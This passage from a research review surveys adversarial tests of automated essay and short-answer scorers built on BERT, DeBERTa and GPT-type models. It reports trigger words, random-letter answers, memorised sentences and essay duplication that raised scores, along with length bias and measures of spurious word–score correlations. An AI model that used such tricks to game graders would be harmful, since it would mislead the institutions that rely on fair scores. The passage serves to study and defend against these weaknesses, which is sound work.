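The abstract reports "score changes" in about 95% of essays, which may include both increases and decreases. If so, the figure doesn't measure how often the triggers had the intended effect.

The lower percentages are also hard to judge because Singla and colleagues don't report what three random words would do. If the predictions were not rounded, almost any insertion would move them slightly, and random words might raise about half of the scores. In a sample of 100 essays, that figure would usually fall between 40% and 60% by chance. All six results for raising scores on prompts 7 and 8 are in that range. The triggers for raising scores on prompt 4, at 89% to 100%, clearly did much better than chance.

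On average, raising scores was easier than lowering them, as Singla and colleagues say, but on prompts 7 and 8 lowering was easier for all three scorers. The starting scores may explain some of this, because an essay near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall.

The position of the trigger could also matter. Singla and colleagues show triggers at the start of essays, the part SkipFlow relied on most, but give no results for the same words in the last paragraph.

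### Attributions and human judgments of the altered essays

Across 150 essays, the trigger words had about three times the attribution of words in a normal essay. This suggests that the words themselves changed the score, rather than, say, the shift they caused in the position of the rest of the text. But it isn't independent evidence of a fault. The search used gradients to choose words with a large effect on the score, and the attribution method also relies on gradients, so it was likely to give those words high attributions.

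Singla and colleagues also asked two experts, each with more than five years' experience in language testing, to compare 50 altered essays with the originals. The experts thought the trigger words should lower the score slightly. By that standard, the scorer was wrong to raise a score because of a trigger, and when it lowered one, its only error was the size of the drop. The trigger "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered an average essay's score by about one and a half points on a scale of 1 to 6.

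The experts could see both versions and did not rescore the essays, so the exercise doesn't show how much a rater would deduct in practice. Still, it makes a two-point rise for three unconnected words hard to defend.

### The link to word–score correlations

The experiments up to this point show that certain words moved the scores, but not why. Singla and colleagues argued that the scorers had learned biases in the training data. As evidence, they calculated how strongly some trigger words went with particular scores, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

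PMI(w, s) = log [P(s | w) / P(s)]

P(s) is the share of all essays with score s, and P(s | w) is the share among essays that contain word w. If 10% of all essays get the top score but 40% of those with "homesickness" do, the ratio P(s | w) / P(s) is 4, and the PMI is its base-2 logarithm, 2. A PMI of 0 means the score is as common among essays with the word as among all essays.

Some of their results are:

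| Trigger word | Prompt | Score | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| adopt | 4 | 3 | 1.86 |
| homesickness | 4 | 3 | 1.78 |
| conclution | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| wich | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| write | 3 | 0 | 3.28 |
| feautures | 3 | 0 | 3.10 |
| reservoir | 3 | 3 | 1.27 |

Essays on both prompts are scored from 0 to 3. Singla and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm. If it is 2, the value for "homesickness" means that essays with the word were 3.4 times as likely as the average essay to get the top score. If the logarithm is natural, they were 5.9 times as likely.

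PMI values for different scores are not directly comparable. P(s | w) can't exceed 1, so PMI can't exceed log(1/P(s)). If half of all essays get a score of 1, a word found only in those essays has a base-2 PMI of 1 with that score. For a score that one essay in 16 receives, the maximum is 4. The low value for "wich" may therefore mean only that a score of 1 was common.

All the values are positive, so each word occurred more often than expected with the score beside it. Some of the correlations look reasonable. Both prompts asked students to respond to a source text, and students may need the words "homesickness" and "reservoir" to discuss it. "Conclution" and "feautures" are spelling mistakes, which weaker writers make more often.

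The table is weak evidence that such correlations made the words into triggers. It has no comparison with words that the search did not select, so readers cannot tell whether triggers have unusually high PMI or whether thousands of harmless words have similar values. Singla and colleagues note that some triggers were very uncommon in the data, and a rare word can easily have a high PMI by chance. The table also leaves out the words from their most striking examples, such as "loyalty" and "grandkids".

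They also write that trigger words co-occur unusually often with certain scores, but then that the most harmful triggers have the lowest PMI with the classes they affect most. If the second statement is literally true of the scores in the table, it counts against their explanation, because the words with the weakest correlations would be the most harmful.

The two statements can both be true. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) describes triggers in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The word "nobody" was strongly correlated with contradictions in the training data. When researchers put it in front of pairs in which one sentence did follow from the other, the model labelled them as contradictions. A trigger can therefore correlate strongly with the label the model wrongly gives and weakly with the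 examples it mislabels. Similarly, "homesickness" might be rare in low-scored essays and still do the most to raise their scores.

However, this does not match the PMI table, which pairs "homesickness" with the top score. "Lowest" could also be a slip for "highest". Singla and colleagues do not list each word's effect on the scores, so the table can't settle the matter. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, where the first author's surname appears as Kumar, Singla and colleagues still attribute the oversensitivity to words with "high co-occurrence" with a score, and still give the figure of about 95%.

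The triggers' other features don't suggest a single cause either. Many of the words were archaic, rare or foreign, such as "yawing", "tallet" and "bibliotheque". Triggers that lowered scores were one and a half times as repetitive as those that raised them and had half as many adjectives. Human raters also dislike repetition, so part of this may be a legitimate pattern that the scorers learned and then applied too strongly.

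A more direct test of the explanation starts from words that correlate with scores, as Ravindran and Choi later did.

### Triggers in short-answer grading

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in programs meant to check whether short answers have the right content. These answers range from a phrase to a paragraph, so an inserted word makes up a larger share of the text than it would in an essay.

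Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020), in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, attacked a BERT-based grader for science questions. The grader compares a student's answer with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or contradictory. They adapted the trigger search to look for words that would make the grader accept incorrect answers. One question asked how to tell which of two minerals is harder. The grader rightly rejected the answer "that it stay the scratch" but accepted it with "none exits" added at the front.

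The search used 1,227 incorrect answers about electricity, from a different collection from the one used to train the grader. Filighera and colleagues then tried the best triggers on the test answers for the original collection. The figures are the percentages of incorrect answers that the grader marked as correct:

| Test answers | Without a trigger | With the best trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New answers to questions in the training data | 12.4% | 21.3% |
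| Answers to new questions | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Answers in new subject areas | 22.0% | 37.1% |

The grader already accepted many wrong answers, and the triggers raised that share by 9 to 15 percentage points. They could have a larger effect on a second grader trained in the same way. When Filighera and colleagues put "nowhere changes" in front of incorrect answers to new questions, the second grader accepted half of them.

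They calculated the effect on an exam with a pass mark of 50%. If the grader accepts 37.5% of wrong answers, a student who gets 20% of the questions right would receive credit for 37.5% of the other 80%, or another 30%, and would just pass. If it accepts 50%, as the second grader did, a student could pass without a single correct answer. But many of the wrong answers that the grader accepted with triggers showed some familiarity with the topic, so a student who wrote complete nonsense would probably do worse than this calculation suggests.

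Longer triggers were less effective here, unlike in the essay experiments. For new answers to familiar questions, the grader accepted 31 incorrect answers with no trigger, 53 with the best two-word triggers, 42 with the best three-word trigger, and nine with the best four-word trigger. The four-word trigger therefore made the grader stricter.

The most successful triggers contained words such as "none", "nowhere" and "anywhere". Filighera and colleagues did not measure how often these words appeared in correct training answers, and they left the reason for the effect to future research. Their results are good evidence that inserted words can change a grade, but they don't show that the grader learned to respond to them from a word–score correlation.

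Trigger phrases like these look odd to a human reader. Filighera (2022) later tried a less conspicuous method, inserting adjectives and adverbs at natural places in incorrect answers. This reduced the accuracy of graders based on the pretrained language models BERT and T5 by 10 to 22 percentage points. People still found the altered answers less natural than the originals.

### Meaningless answers

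Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, used cruder attacks that required no search. They trained two scorers on ten short-answer prompts from a companion dataset to ASAP. One was a conventional classifier whose features were answer length and short sequences of letters and words, and the other was a neural network. They then produced 25,000 bad answers that should all have scored 0, including random letters, random words, lists of nouns from the topic and real answers with their words shuffled.

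The conventional scorer rejected about 77% of the bad answers on average, and the neural network only 53%. Yet the neural network agreed better with human scores on real answers, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the conventional scorer. Both scorers were more likely to accept an answer made from material in the students' answers than one made from general English text.

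On one chemistry prompt, the conventional scorer accepted more than 90% of answers made of random letters. One of these, "nswvtnvakgxpm", received full marks. Ding and colleagues found that the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" were the most important features in the highest-scoring nonsense. They suggest that these pairs were common in good training answers because "ns" and "nv" occur in words such as "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" stands for kilograms.

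The developers included letter sequences because they help a scorer recognise misspelled words. In real answers, "nv" usually comes with the rest of "investigation", so it is reasonable evidence of relevant content. But the scorer still gives credit for "nv" when it appears by itself, even though it is then worthless as evidence.

Ding and colleagues then retrained the scorer without letter sequences and single words. It rejected all the bad answers of most types, but agreed less with human scores on real answers. Removing the suspected features gives stronger evidence of a shortcut than a PMI table does. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a scorer learned a correlation in its training data and applied it where it made no sense. However, the scorer was not a modern neural network, and the removed features were mostly fragments of words.

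The neural network's failures are harder to interpret because Ding and colleagues could not read its features directly. It accepted more than 90% of random-letter answers on a physics prompt. It may have learned to reward particular letter sequences, or it may have given a score above 0 to any text unlike its training answers, since those included no random strings.

Length can produce the same sort of failure. Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, tested short-answer graders based on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on the two collections that Filighera and colleagues had used. The graders rejected more than 95% of short strings of random words, but only 43% of long ones in one collection and 33% in the other. A grader that accepts a long string of random words may be responding to its length rather than to any word in it. The graders did use content, however, since they recognised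 only about half of the correct answers after Willms and Padó removed the nouns.

More recent experiments with essay scorers suggest that susceptibility varies with the underlying model. *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) simulated tricks that students without technical knowledge might try. Simple tricks deceived a BERT-based scorer. A scorer based on Phi-3, a newer language model, was less susceptible but still gave fairly high scores to some of the altered texts.

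## The view that newer scorers read words in context and are weaker on length

Most of the evidence for single-word shortcuts comes from scorers built before 2022. A third view is that newer scorers largely ignore words that don't fit the surrounding text, and that essay length is their more serious weakness. Ravindran and Choi, who both work for ETS, reached this conclusion in 2025 after testing their DeBERTa-based scorer.

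DeBERTa's design gives some reason to expect sensitivity to context. The model starts with the same list of numbers for a word wherever it occurs, then revises that list in 12 successive layers, each of which draws on the other words in the essay. By the last layer, "habitat" has different numbers in a sentence about cutting down forests than in a string of unrelated nouns, so fine-tuning can teach the scorer to reward the first use and not the second. But whether a scorer learns to do so depends on its training. BERT also works this way, and trigger words still changed the scores of BERT-based scorers.

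### Adding words typical of high-scoring essays

Ravindran and Choi trained their scorer on 15,528 PERSUADE essays and tested it on another 10,356, where its QWK was 0.87. They drew ten words at random from the 100 ranked most typical of high-scoring essays and added them to the end of each test essay, as a student might after memorising impressive vocabulary.

For comparison, they added ten words typical of low-scoring essays. In a third version, they added a short paragraph of ornate filler that began "Conceptual dynamics often emerge through the oscillations of undefined frameworks." The table shows the average change in the predicted score, first for all essays and then by the human raters' score for the original.

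| Text added | All | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words typical of high scores | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.12 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Words typical of low scores | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.17 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Ornate filler | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.07 | +0.03 | +0.09 |

None of the additions raised the average score. Adding words typical of high scores lowered it by 0.09 points on a scale of 1 to 6, which is too little to change most essays' scores after rounding. The effects of the two word lists differed by only 0.04 points. In both cases ten disconnected words were added to the end of the essay, so this difference is a better measure of how much the choice of words affected the score. Part of the difference may be justified, because most of the words typical of low scores were misspellings.

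The increases for essays rated 5 or 6 are puzzling because they suggest that words like "presendent" improve a good essay. The reported figures may be missing minus signs. If the low-scoring words had raised essays rated 5 by 0.17 points, the overall average could not have fallen by 0.13 unless very few essays were rated 5. Whatever their sign, the average changes were all smaller than 0.2 points.

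This is the strongest evidence for the view that newer scorers discount words out of context. The added words came from the scorer's own training essays, so it could have learned that they went with high scores. The result also held across more than 10,000 essays and at almost every score level. A scorer that only added up word values would have rewarded the high-scoring words and would not have taken an average of 2.1 points off essays whose words had been shuffled. Ravindran and Choi suggest that the scorer may have detected a mismatch between the essay's topic and the added words.

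### What random insertion can miss

Ravindran and Choi describe their study as preliminary. They tested one kind of model, chose the number of words by intuition and used a single piece of filler. They also didn't try adding ten ordinary words, so the small overall change could be the sum of two larger, opposing ones. If an incoherent ending lowered an essay's score by 0.3 points and the extra words raised it by 0.21, the net change would still be −0.09.

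The choice of words also makes the test easier for the scorer. The list was drawn from essays on 15 prompts, so a word near the top may have been a sign of quality on only one of them. "Extracurriculars" would fit an essay about school activities but not one about driverless cars. Most of the randomly drawn words were probably off topic for the essay they were added to. A student who knows the topic in advance could choose more suitable words and work them into sentences.

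A random draw also measures the average effect of the words, while a student who wants to cheat needs only the best ones. Suppose that ten of the 100 words each raise a score by 0.1 points and the other 90 each lower it by 0.02. A typical draw of ten words would contain one helpful word and nine unhelpful ones, changing the score by 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08. That is close to the published average, and the standard deviation across essays would be about the same as the published 0.1. But a student who added only the ten helpful words would gain a full point, if their effects are additive.

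The same standard deviation makes it unlikely that any single word in the top 100 raises scores by a full point. Each word would appear in about a tenth of the draws, so a word with that effect would give the changes a standard deviation of at least 0.3, assuming that each essay received its own draw. But the most damaging words may be outside the top 100, since a word can change a scorer's output without correlating strongly with scores in the training data.

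Searching for damaging words is therefore a harder test than picking words at random from those that correlate with scores. Such searches still succeed against other recent models that score text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives examples of successful word swaps against models that rank search results and models that rate chatbot answers.

### Repeating the essay

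Adding length had a much larger effect than adding vocabulary. Ravindran and Choi repeated each test essay once, doubling its length, and then twice, tripling it:

| Change | All | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated once | +0.93 | +0.82 | +0.91 | +0.99 | +1.04 | +0.78 | +0.27 |
| Repeated twice | +1.28 | +1.12 | +1.42 | +1.49 | +1.33 | +0.71 | +0.01 |

After rounding, nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least one point, and around 10% gained two. Of the tripled essays, about half gained one point and 40% gained two. Very few essays lost points, so a student would have risked little by trying it. The gains were smallest for essays rated 6, which were already near the top of the scale.

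Repeating paragraphs was also the most effective trick against e-rater in 2001. Both scorers were trained on essays in which longer usually meant better. In ordinary essays, extra length normally comes with extra ideas and examples, so the DeBERTa scorer would have had almost no training examples from which to learn the difference between a longer argument and the same argument repeated.

Another result fits this explanation. When Ravindran and Choi shuffled the order of passages separated by line breaks, the average score fell by only 0.06 points. If the order of an argument affects the score so little, the scorer may also fail to detect that the second half of an essay is a copy of the first.

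Repetition is easy to catch, as Ravindran and Choi acknowledge, because a simple program can compare an essay's passages with each other. Their experiment also provides little evidence about the scores of honest students, who don't duplicate their own text. A scorer could overrate repeated text and still give ordinary long essays the right amount of credit. To check this, they would need to compare how closely the scorer's predictions and the human scores each correlate with length in unaltered essays, and they don't report that comparison.

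### Length in earlier neural scorers

Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, had already studied length in unaltered essays. They found an average correlation between length and human score of 0.70 on the ASAP prompts and 0.59 in a collection of TOEFL essays. They suspected that neural scorers did well on ASAP partly because they had learned to use length, even though they were not given a word count.

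To test this, they made length easier for a simple network to use. The network reads an essay word by word and produces a list of numbers, hₜ, at each word. Scorers of this kind commonly average the lists over the n words of the essay, which removes much of the information about length. Jeon and Strube divided their sum by N, the average length of essays on the prompt, instead:

(1/N) Σ hₜ = (n/N) × (1/n) Σ hₜ

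The right-hand side is the ordinary average multiplied by n/N, the essay's length divided by the average essay length. If the average essay has 200 words, the numbers for a 300-word essay are all multiplied by 1.5.

This change raised the network's average QWK on ASAP from 0.736 to 0.766, slightly above the 0.764 of more elaborate networks from previous years. On the TOEFL essays, where length predicts the score less well, it made almost no difference. Jeon and Strube concluded that the strong link between length and score in ASAP may have influenced earlier neural scorers.

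The results for individual prompts make this conclusion less secure. About 70% of the gain on ASAP came from prompt 8, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. According to the paper, prompt 8 is the only prompt where length and score have a rather low correlation, so it is not clear why information about length should help most there.

They also tried the change on XLNet, a pretrained network that can process essays of any length. Its average QWK on ASAP rose by only 0.001. Either length information doesn't help XLNet score essays, or XLNet was already measuring length. The duplication results make the second explanation plausible for pretrained networks generally, though they come from a different network and different essays.

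As an alternative to length, Jeon and Strube gave the scorer information about word–score correlations. They sorted the training essays into low, middle and high groups and measured how far the vocabulary of a new essay differed from that of each group. The measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

KL = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where p(x) is word x's share of all the words in the group's essays, and q(x) is its share in the new essay. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. With these three numbers added, the XLNet scorer's average QWK on ASAP was 0.786, compared with 0.767 for the version that adjusted for length. Its accuracy on the TOEFL essays rose from 71.8% to 72.8%.

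Like e-rater's content vector analysis, this method compares an essay's vocabulary with that of essays at different score levels. It was proposed as a way to reduce dependence on length, but it increased dependence on the words typical of each level. Length may still have affected scores, since a short essay has room for fewer of those words.

### A scorer that penalised repetition

Some recent scorers do not reward repetition. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system in which language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series check a response for particular features, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict. A regression, as in the oldest essay scorers, then combines the features into a score from 1 to 5, so a word affects the score only if it changes which features the language models detect.

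The responses came from a situational judgment test, which describes a difficult situation and asks students what they would do. Walsh and Ivan took 545 responses, averaging 54 words, and added different kinds of text to them. They reported the results as Cohen's d, which is the change in the average score divided by a standard deviation:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

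Dividing by the standard deviation makes it easier to compare tests with different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Text added | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| A copy of the response | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A statement of the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A memorised, formulaic sentence | 3.28 | 0.16 |

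Repeating the response lowered the average by 0.29 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) gives a standard deviation of about 1 for the human scores in ASAP 2.0, which extends the PERSUADE corpus. On that basis, the 0.93-point gain for doubled essays in the DeBERTa experiment was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, nearly four times as large as the other scorer's response and in the opposite direction.

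The formulaic sentence, "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational ..." raised the average by 0.17 points. The effect is small, but a student could memorise the sentence and use it in many answers. It isn't clearly a shortcut, because it describes an attitude the test is meant to reward. Still, a student who adds it to every answer has shown much less than one who explains how to be respectful in a particular dispute.

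Walsh and Ivan also used a language model to rewrite the responses in simpler or more complex English. They concluded that vocabulary and sentence structure had little influence, since moderate changes had effects of about 0.1 or less. But the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest version to 3.22 for the most complex, a difference slightly larger than the penalty for repetition. The simplest responses were also shorter and may have lost some content, so this difference is not all due to style.

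These results are encouraging, but they come from a favourable case. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, which provides the test. More importantly, the test was not meant to measure writing quality, so the developers could design a system to ignore vocabulary. Scoring a writing test is harder because the system must reward good word choice without rewarding words that only appear well chosen. The responses were also far shorter than most essays, which may make repetition more obvious.

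### General language models

Newer scorers have quite different strengths. General-purpose language models not trained on scored essays might avoid both problems, but they often agree less with human scores. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results on short-answer scoring and found that GPT-type models did worse on average than models with an encoder, such as BERT.

The evidence on length is mixed. Kucia and colleagues compared essay length with human scores and with scores from Llama-3.1-70B, which was not trained on the essays. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a collection written by American school students, and from two collections written by people learning English.

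| Collection | Correlation of length with human score | Correlation of length with model's score |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues interpret the ASAP 2.0 result as a sign that the model followed the rubric more strictly than human raters and gave less weight to length. But the model's scores agreed only moderately with the human ones, and errors unrelated to length would also weaken the correlation with length. The ELLIPSE result is harder to explain as noise, because random error in the human scores could account for the gap only if it made up about 70% of their variation. On those essays, the model probably gave too much credit for length, or for something that accompanies it.

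Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found the opposite problem when they tested six GPT and Llama models on essays from ASAP and DREsS. The models tended to overrate short, underdeveloped essays and underrate long ones with minor language errors. Some of this may have little to do with length, because the models also avoided very high and very low scores. A scorer that does so will overrate weak essays, which are usually short, and underrate strong ones, which are usually long.

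The instructions given to a model may also affect length bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no length bias when language models graded exam answers with a rubric that assigned points to each part. Without the rubric, scores rose and the models agreed less with each other. Such a rubric may work less well for essays, whose quality is harder to divide into separate points.

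Recent models do seem to reward vocabulary. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked psychology assignments from three British universities. The researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, including length, variety of vocabulary and sentence complexity. In the main comparison of 608 assignments, the models' combined mark correlated reliably with 20 of the features, while the human mark correlated reliably with only five. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report on the same project, found that the range of words in an assignment was the strongest predictor of the combined mark.

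The contrast between 20 and five features probably exaggerates the difference. As Corsi and colleagues point out, averaging the marks of several models removes some of their individual error, which makes correlations easier to detect. Each assignment had only one human mark, so the human marks lacked this advantage. The pattern was also absent at one university, Nottingham, where the models' mark had the stronger correlation for only 14 of the 33 features. The study also can't show that a wider vocabulary caused a higher mark, because nobody altered the assignments and students who understand the subject may also use more varied words.

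Rewriting essays gives more direct evidence. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), informal language lowered essay scores by an average of 1.90 points out of ten with a LLaMA model and 1.20 with a Qwen model. Grammar errors lowered them by 0.60 and 0.30 points. A rubric that asks for formal vocabulary would justify some of the penalty for informality, but the result shows that a language model can respond strongly to wording even without training on scored essays. Because the changes ran throughout each text, a scorer could show this effect and still be unaffected by ten stray words at the end.

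Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, investigated whether language models assess vocabulary separately from other qualities. They studied 25 fairly small models, none of which had been trained to score essays or follow instructions. They took good responses from an English test in Taiwan and had another language model write worse versions, some with weaker vocabulary and others with weaker grammar. For each quality, they used the difference between a model's internal numbers for the good and worse versions to find a "direction". They could then shift those numbers along that direction and see how the score changed.

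Pushing a model in the direction that matched a response's weakness, such as the grammar direction for a response with bad grammar, helped only slightly more than pushing it in the other direction. The difference was about 2% of the total effect, and it should have been much larger if the models assessed grammar and vocabulary separately. They seem to have had something closer to a general measure of quality than a separate vocabulary score. A developer who used this method to make such a model less sensitive to vocabulary would therefore change its sensitivity to grammar by nearly as much.

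## Which word–score correlations are spurious, and how to find them

Counting words can show that "habitat" is more common in high-scored essays, but not whether the word is a sound reason for a higher score. Researchers have two main standards for this. Under the more lenient one, a correlation is sound if the word reflects the construct the test measures, such as good vocabulary in a writing test. Under the stricter one, a correlation between a single word and a label is never sound, because a word's meaning depends on the text around it.

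### Whether the word reflects the construct

Tests measure different constructs, so the same word can be fair evidence in one and irrelevant in another. The PERSUADE rubric's criteria include varied vocabulary and few errors, so a scorer can fairly take off points for the misspelling "presendent". The same deduction would be wrong in Walsh and Ivan's situational judgment test, because they treated writing proficiency as irrelevant.

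When a test does cover language, language features can correlate strongly with scores. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that in a French test for learners, the number of errors correlated at −0.79 with the writer's level, and the variety of words at 0.64. *ICLE++* (2026) covers 1,006 persuasive essays with separate scores for traits such as vocabulary and technical quality. Persuasiveness correlated most strongly with overall quality, at 0.72. Scores for vocabulary, sentence structure and technical quality tended to rise and fall together, so a word that signals one of these traits probably carries some information about the other two.

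These figures describe whole essays, and a single word gives much less evidence of the same quality. A scorer might penalise "presendent" but not "presidant", because only the first appeared in its training essays. It would be responding to spelling, which is relevant, but measuring it badly.

It also helps to ask where a correlation comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how someone collected the data. Weak spellers misspell "president" wherever they write, so the misspelling would probably correlate with low scores in any large collection of student essays. If "stewardship" correlates with high scores only because one strong class learned the word from its teacher, the correlation would disappear in a collection without that class.

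A correlation that exists in the world can still be spurious. Students at well-funded schools might mention the school orchestra more often and also write better, but mentioning an orchestra doesn't make an essay better written. School funding would be an example of what *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes as a factor that carries information about both the text and the label.

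### The argument that every single-word correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for the stricter standard in *Competency Problems*. In their example, the word "amazing" appears more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader judges a review by how its words combine, because a reviewer can also write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically. A program that relies on "amazing" by itself has learned how often reviewers use the word in praise without learning to understand the text.

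They define a "competency problem" as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. If there are two equally common labels, p(label | word) is therefore 0.5 for every word, and any departure from that is spurious by definition.

They also offer a simple model of how such departures arise. Suppose someone building a dataset draws examples from an ideal source in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Whenever a negative review contains the word, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. For every positive review with "amazing", 1 − r negative ones remain, so

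p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If the person rejects none of these negative reviews (r = 0), the result is 0.5. If they reject half, it is 0.67. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't bring the result back to 0.5, and it makes the difference from 0.5 easier to detect.

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" predicts positive reviews and that using it helps classify reviews accurately. They object to relying on the word only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

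### Whether the argument fits essay scoring

The model of data collection fits essays poorly. One of the main datasets that Gardner and colleagues analysed is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs written to order. Crowd workers read a sentence and wrote one that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers relied on habits, such as writing that somebody was sleeping to contradict any activity. A simple program given only the second sentence chose the right label for 67% of the pairs, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Students don't write essays to match a score assigned in advance. There is no reason to think that strong and weak writers would use every word equally often in an ideal collection.

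The labels also differ. Whether one sentence contradicts another depends on how the two relate, but an essay's score depends partly on individual words when the rubric covers spelling, because a misspelling such as "presendent" is a mistake in almost any sentence.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, raise a more general difficulty, which is that context can reverse the meaning of phrases as well as words. They imagine a training set of four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word is informative. But a program could memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". By the same reasoning, correlations between two-word phrases and labels are spurious, then those for three-word phrases, and so on up to whole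 texts, which leaves nothing to learn from the data. They also point out that readers need default meanings, because context often doesn't make clear what a writer meant.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the strict standard treats different kinds of correlation alike. If people who review pizza restaurants mostly like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" keeps the opinion the same, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein worries more about the correlation with "pizza", since it would disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza.

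This suggests testing an essay by changing the word and asking whether a careful rater would change the score. We can't determine that from a correlation. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express this kind of test as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits would change a text's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would give that label to a text that had a different one. A film director's name scores low on both, so a program should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but isn't sufficient, so even an ideal reader would use it along with the rest of the sentence.

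These definitions work well for single sentences but are awkward to apply to essays. Replacing one word in a 400-word essay will rarely change a whole-number score, so nearly every word would count as unnecessary. The definitions make more sense for a property of the whole essay, such as its spelling. Correcting every misspelling could raise an essay's score, but perfect spelling would not earn a top score for an essay with no argument. A scorer should therefore treat spelling as one consideration among several.

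The strict standard is therefore too broad as a definition for essay scoring, because it would classify evidence that the rubric tells raters to use as spurious. Its reasoning still applies to any word whose value depends on how the writer uses it, including most of the words that a student could memorise to gain marks.

### A misspelling, a topic word, a connective and a rare word

**A misspelling** such as "presendent" is the easiest case to defend, because spelling is part of what a writing test measures and the meaning of the error hardly depends on context. The main danger is giving it too much weight, since a student who makes the same mistake six times has shown only one gap in their spelling.

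A topic word such as "habitat" is fair evidence of essay quality when it comes with an explanation of what happens to animals after people cut down a forest, but poor evidence when it appears in a list of nouns. The word may also correlate with scores on only one prompt.

A correlation can also understate how much a word matters. Suppose 60% of strong writers and 60% of weak writers use the connective "however", but only the strong writers use it to introduce a real contrast. The word's correlation with scores is then zero, yet replacing it with "therefore" in a good essay would damage the argument, and a rater might notice. Eisenstein makes the same point about negation words, which can affect the correct label without being correlated with it.

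A rare word that appears in two essays, both with top scores, may have no real connection with quality. A researcher has to rule out chance before asking whether the correlation reflects the construct.

### Three ways to measure the correlation

One measure is pointwise mutual information, which Singla and colleagues used for their table of trigger words:

PMI = ln [p(band | word) / p(band)]

The formula has no term for the number of essays behind the estimate, so two essays out of two produce the same value as 200 out of 200.

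A second measure compares the odds of the word in two groups. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, developed it further in a study of political speeches. For essays, let y be the number of times the word occurs in a group and n the total number of words in that group. Add a small number α to the count of every word in the vocabulary, and call the total amount added α₀. Then a = y + α is the smoothed count for the word and b = n + α₀ − a is the smoothed count for all the other words. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

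δ = ln (a_high / b_high) − ln (a_low / b_low)

Without the smoothing, δ would be almost the same as Attali's differential word use. Monroe and colleagues then divide by the standard error, which is large for rare words:

z = δ / √(1/a_high + 1/b_high + 1/a_low + 1/b_low)

They show why this step matters using speeches about abortion in the US Senate. Simple differences in proportions ranked common words such as "the" and "to" highest. Smoothed log-odds ratios favoured obscure words, including forms of "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". After they divided these ratios by their standard errors, the top words reflected how each party discussed abortion, with Republicans talking about the baby and Democrats about women and their right to choose.

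Gardner and colleagues use a simpler z-statistic, which for essays is

z = (p(band | word) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of essays containing the word, and p₀ is the share of them expected in the band if the word were unrelated to the score. They set p₀ to one-third for SNLI, which has three equally common labels. Essay scores are not evenly distributed, so p₀ should be the share of all essays in the band. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, made this change for another dataset whose labels are not equally common.

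### A worked example

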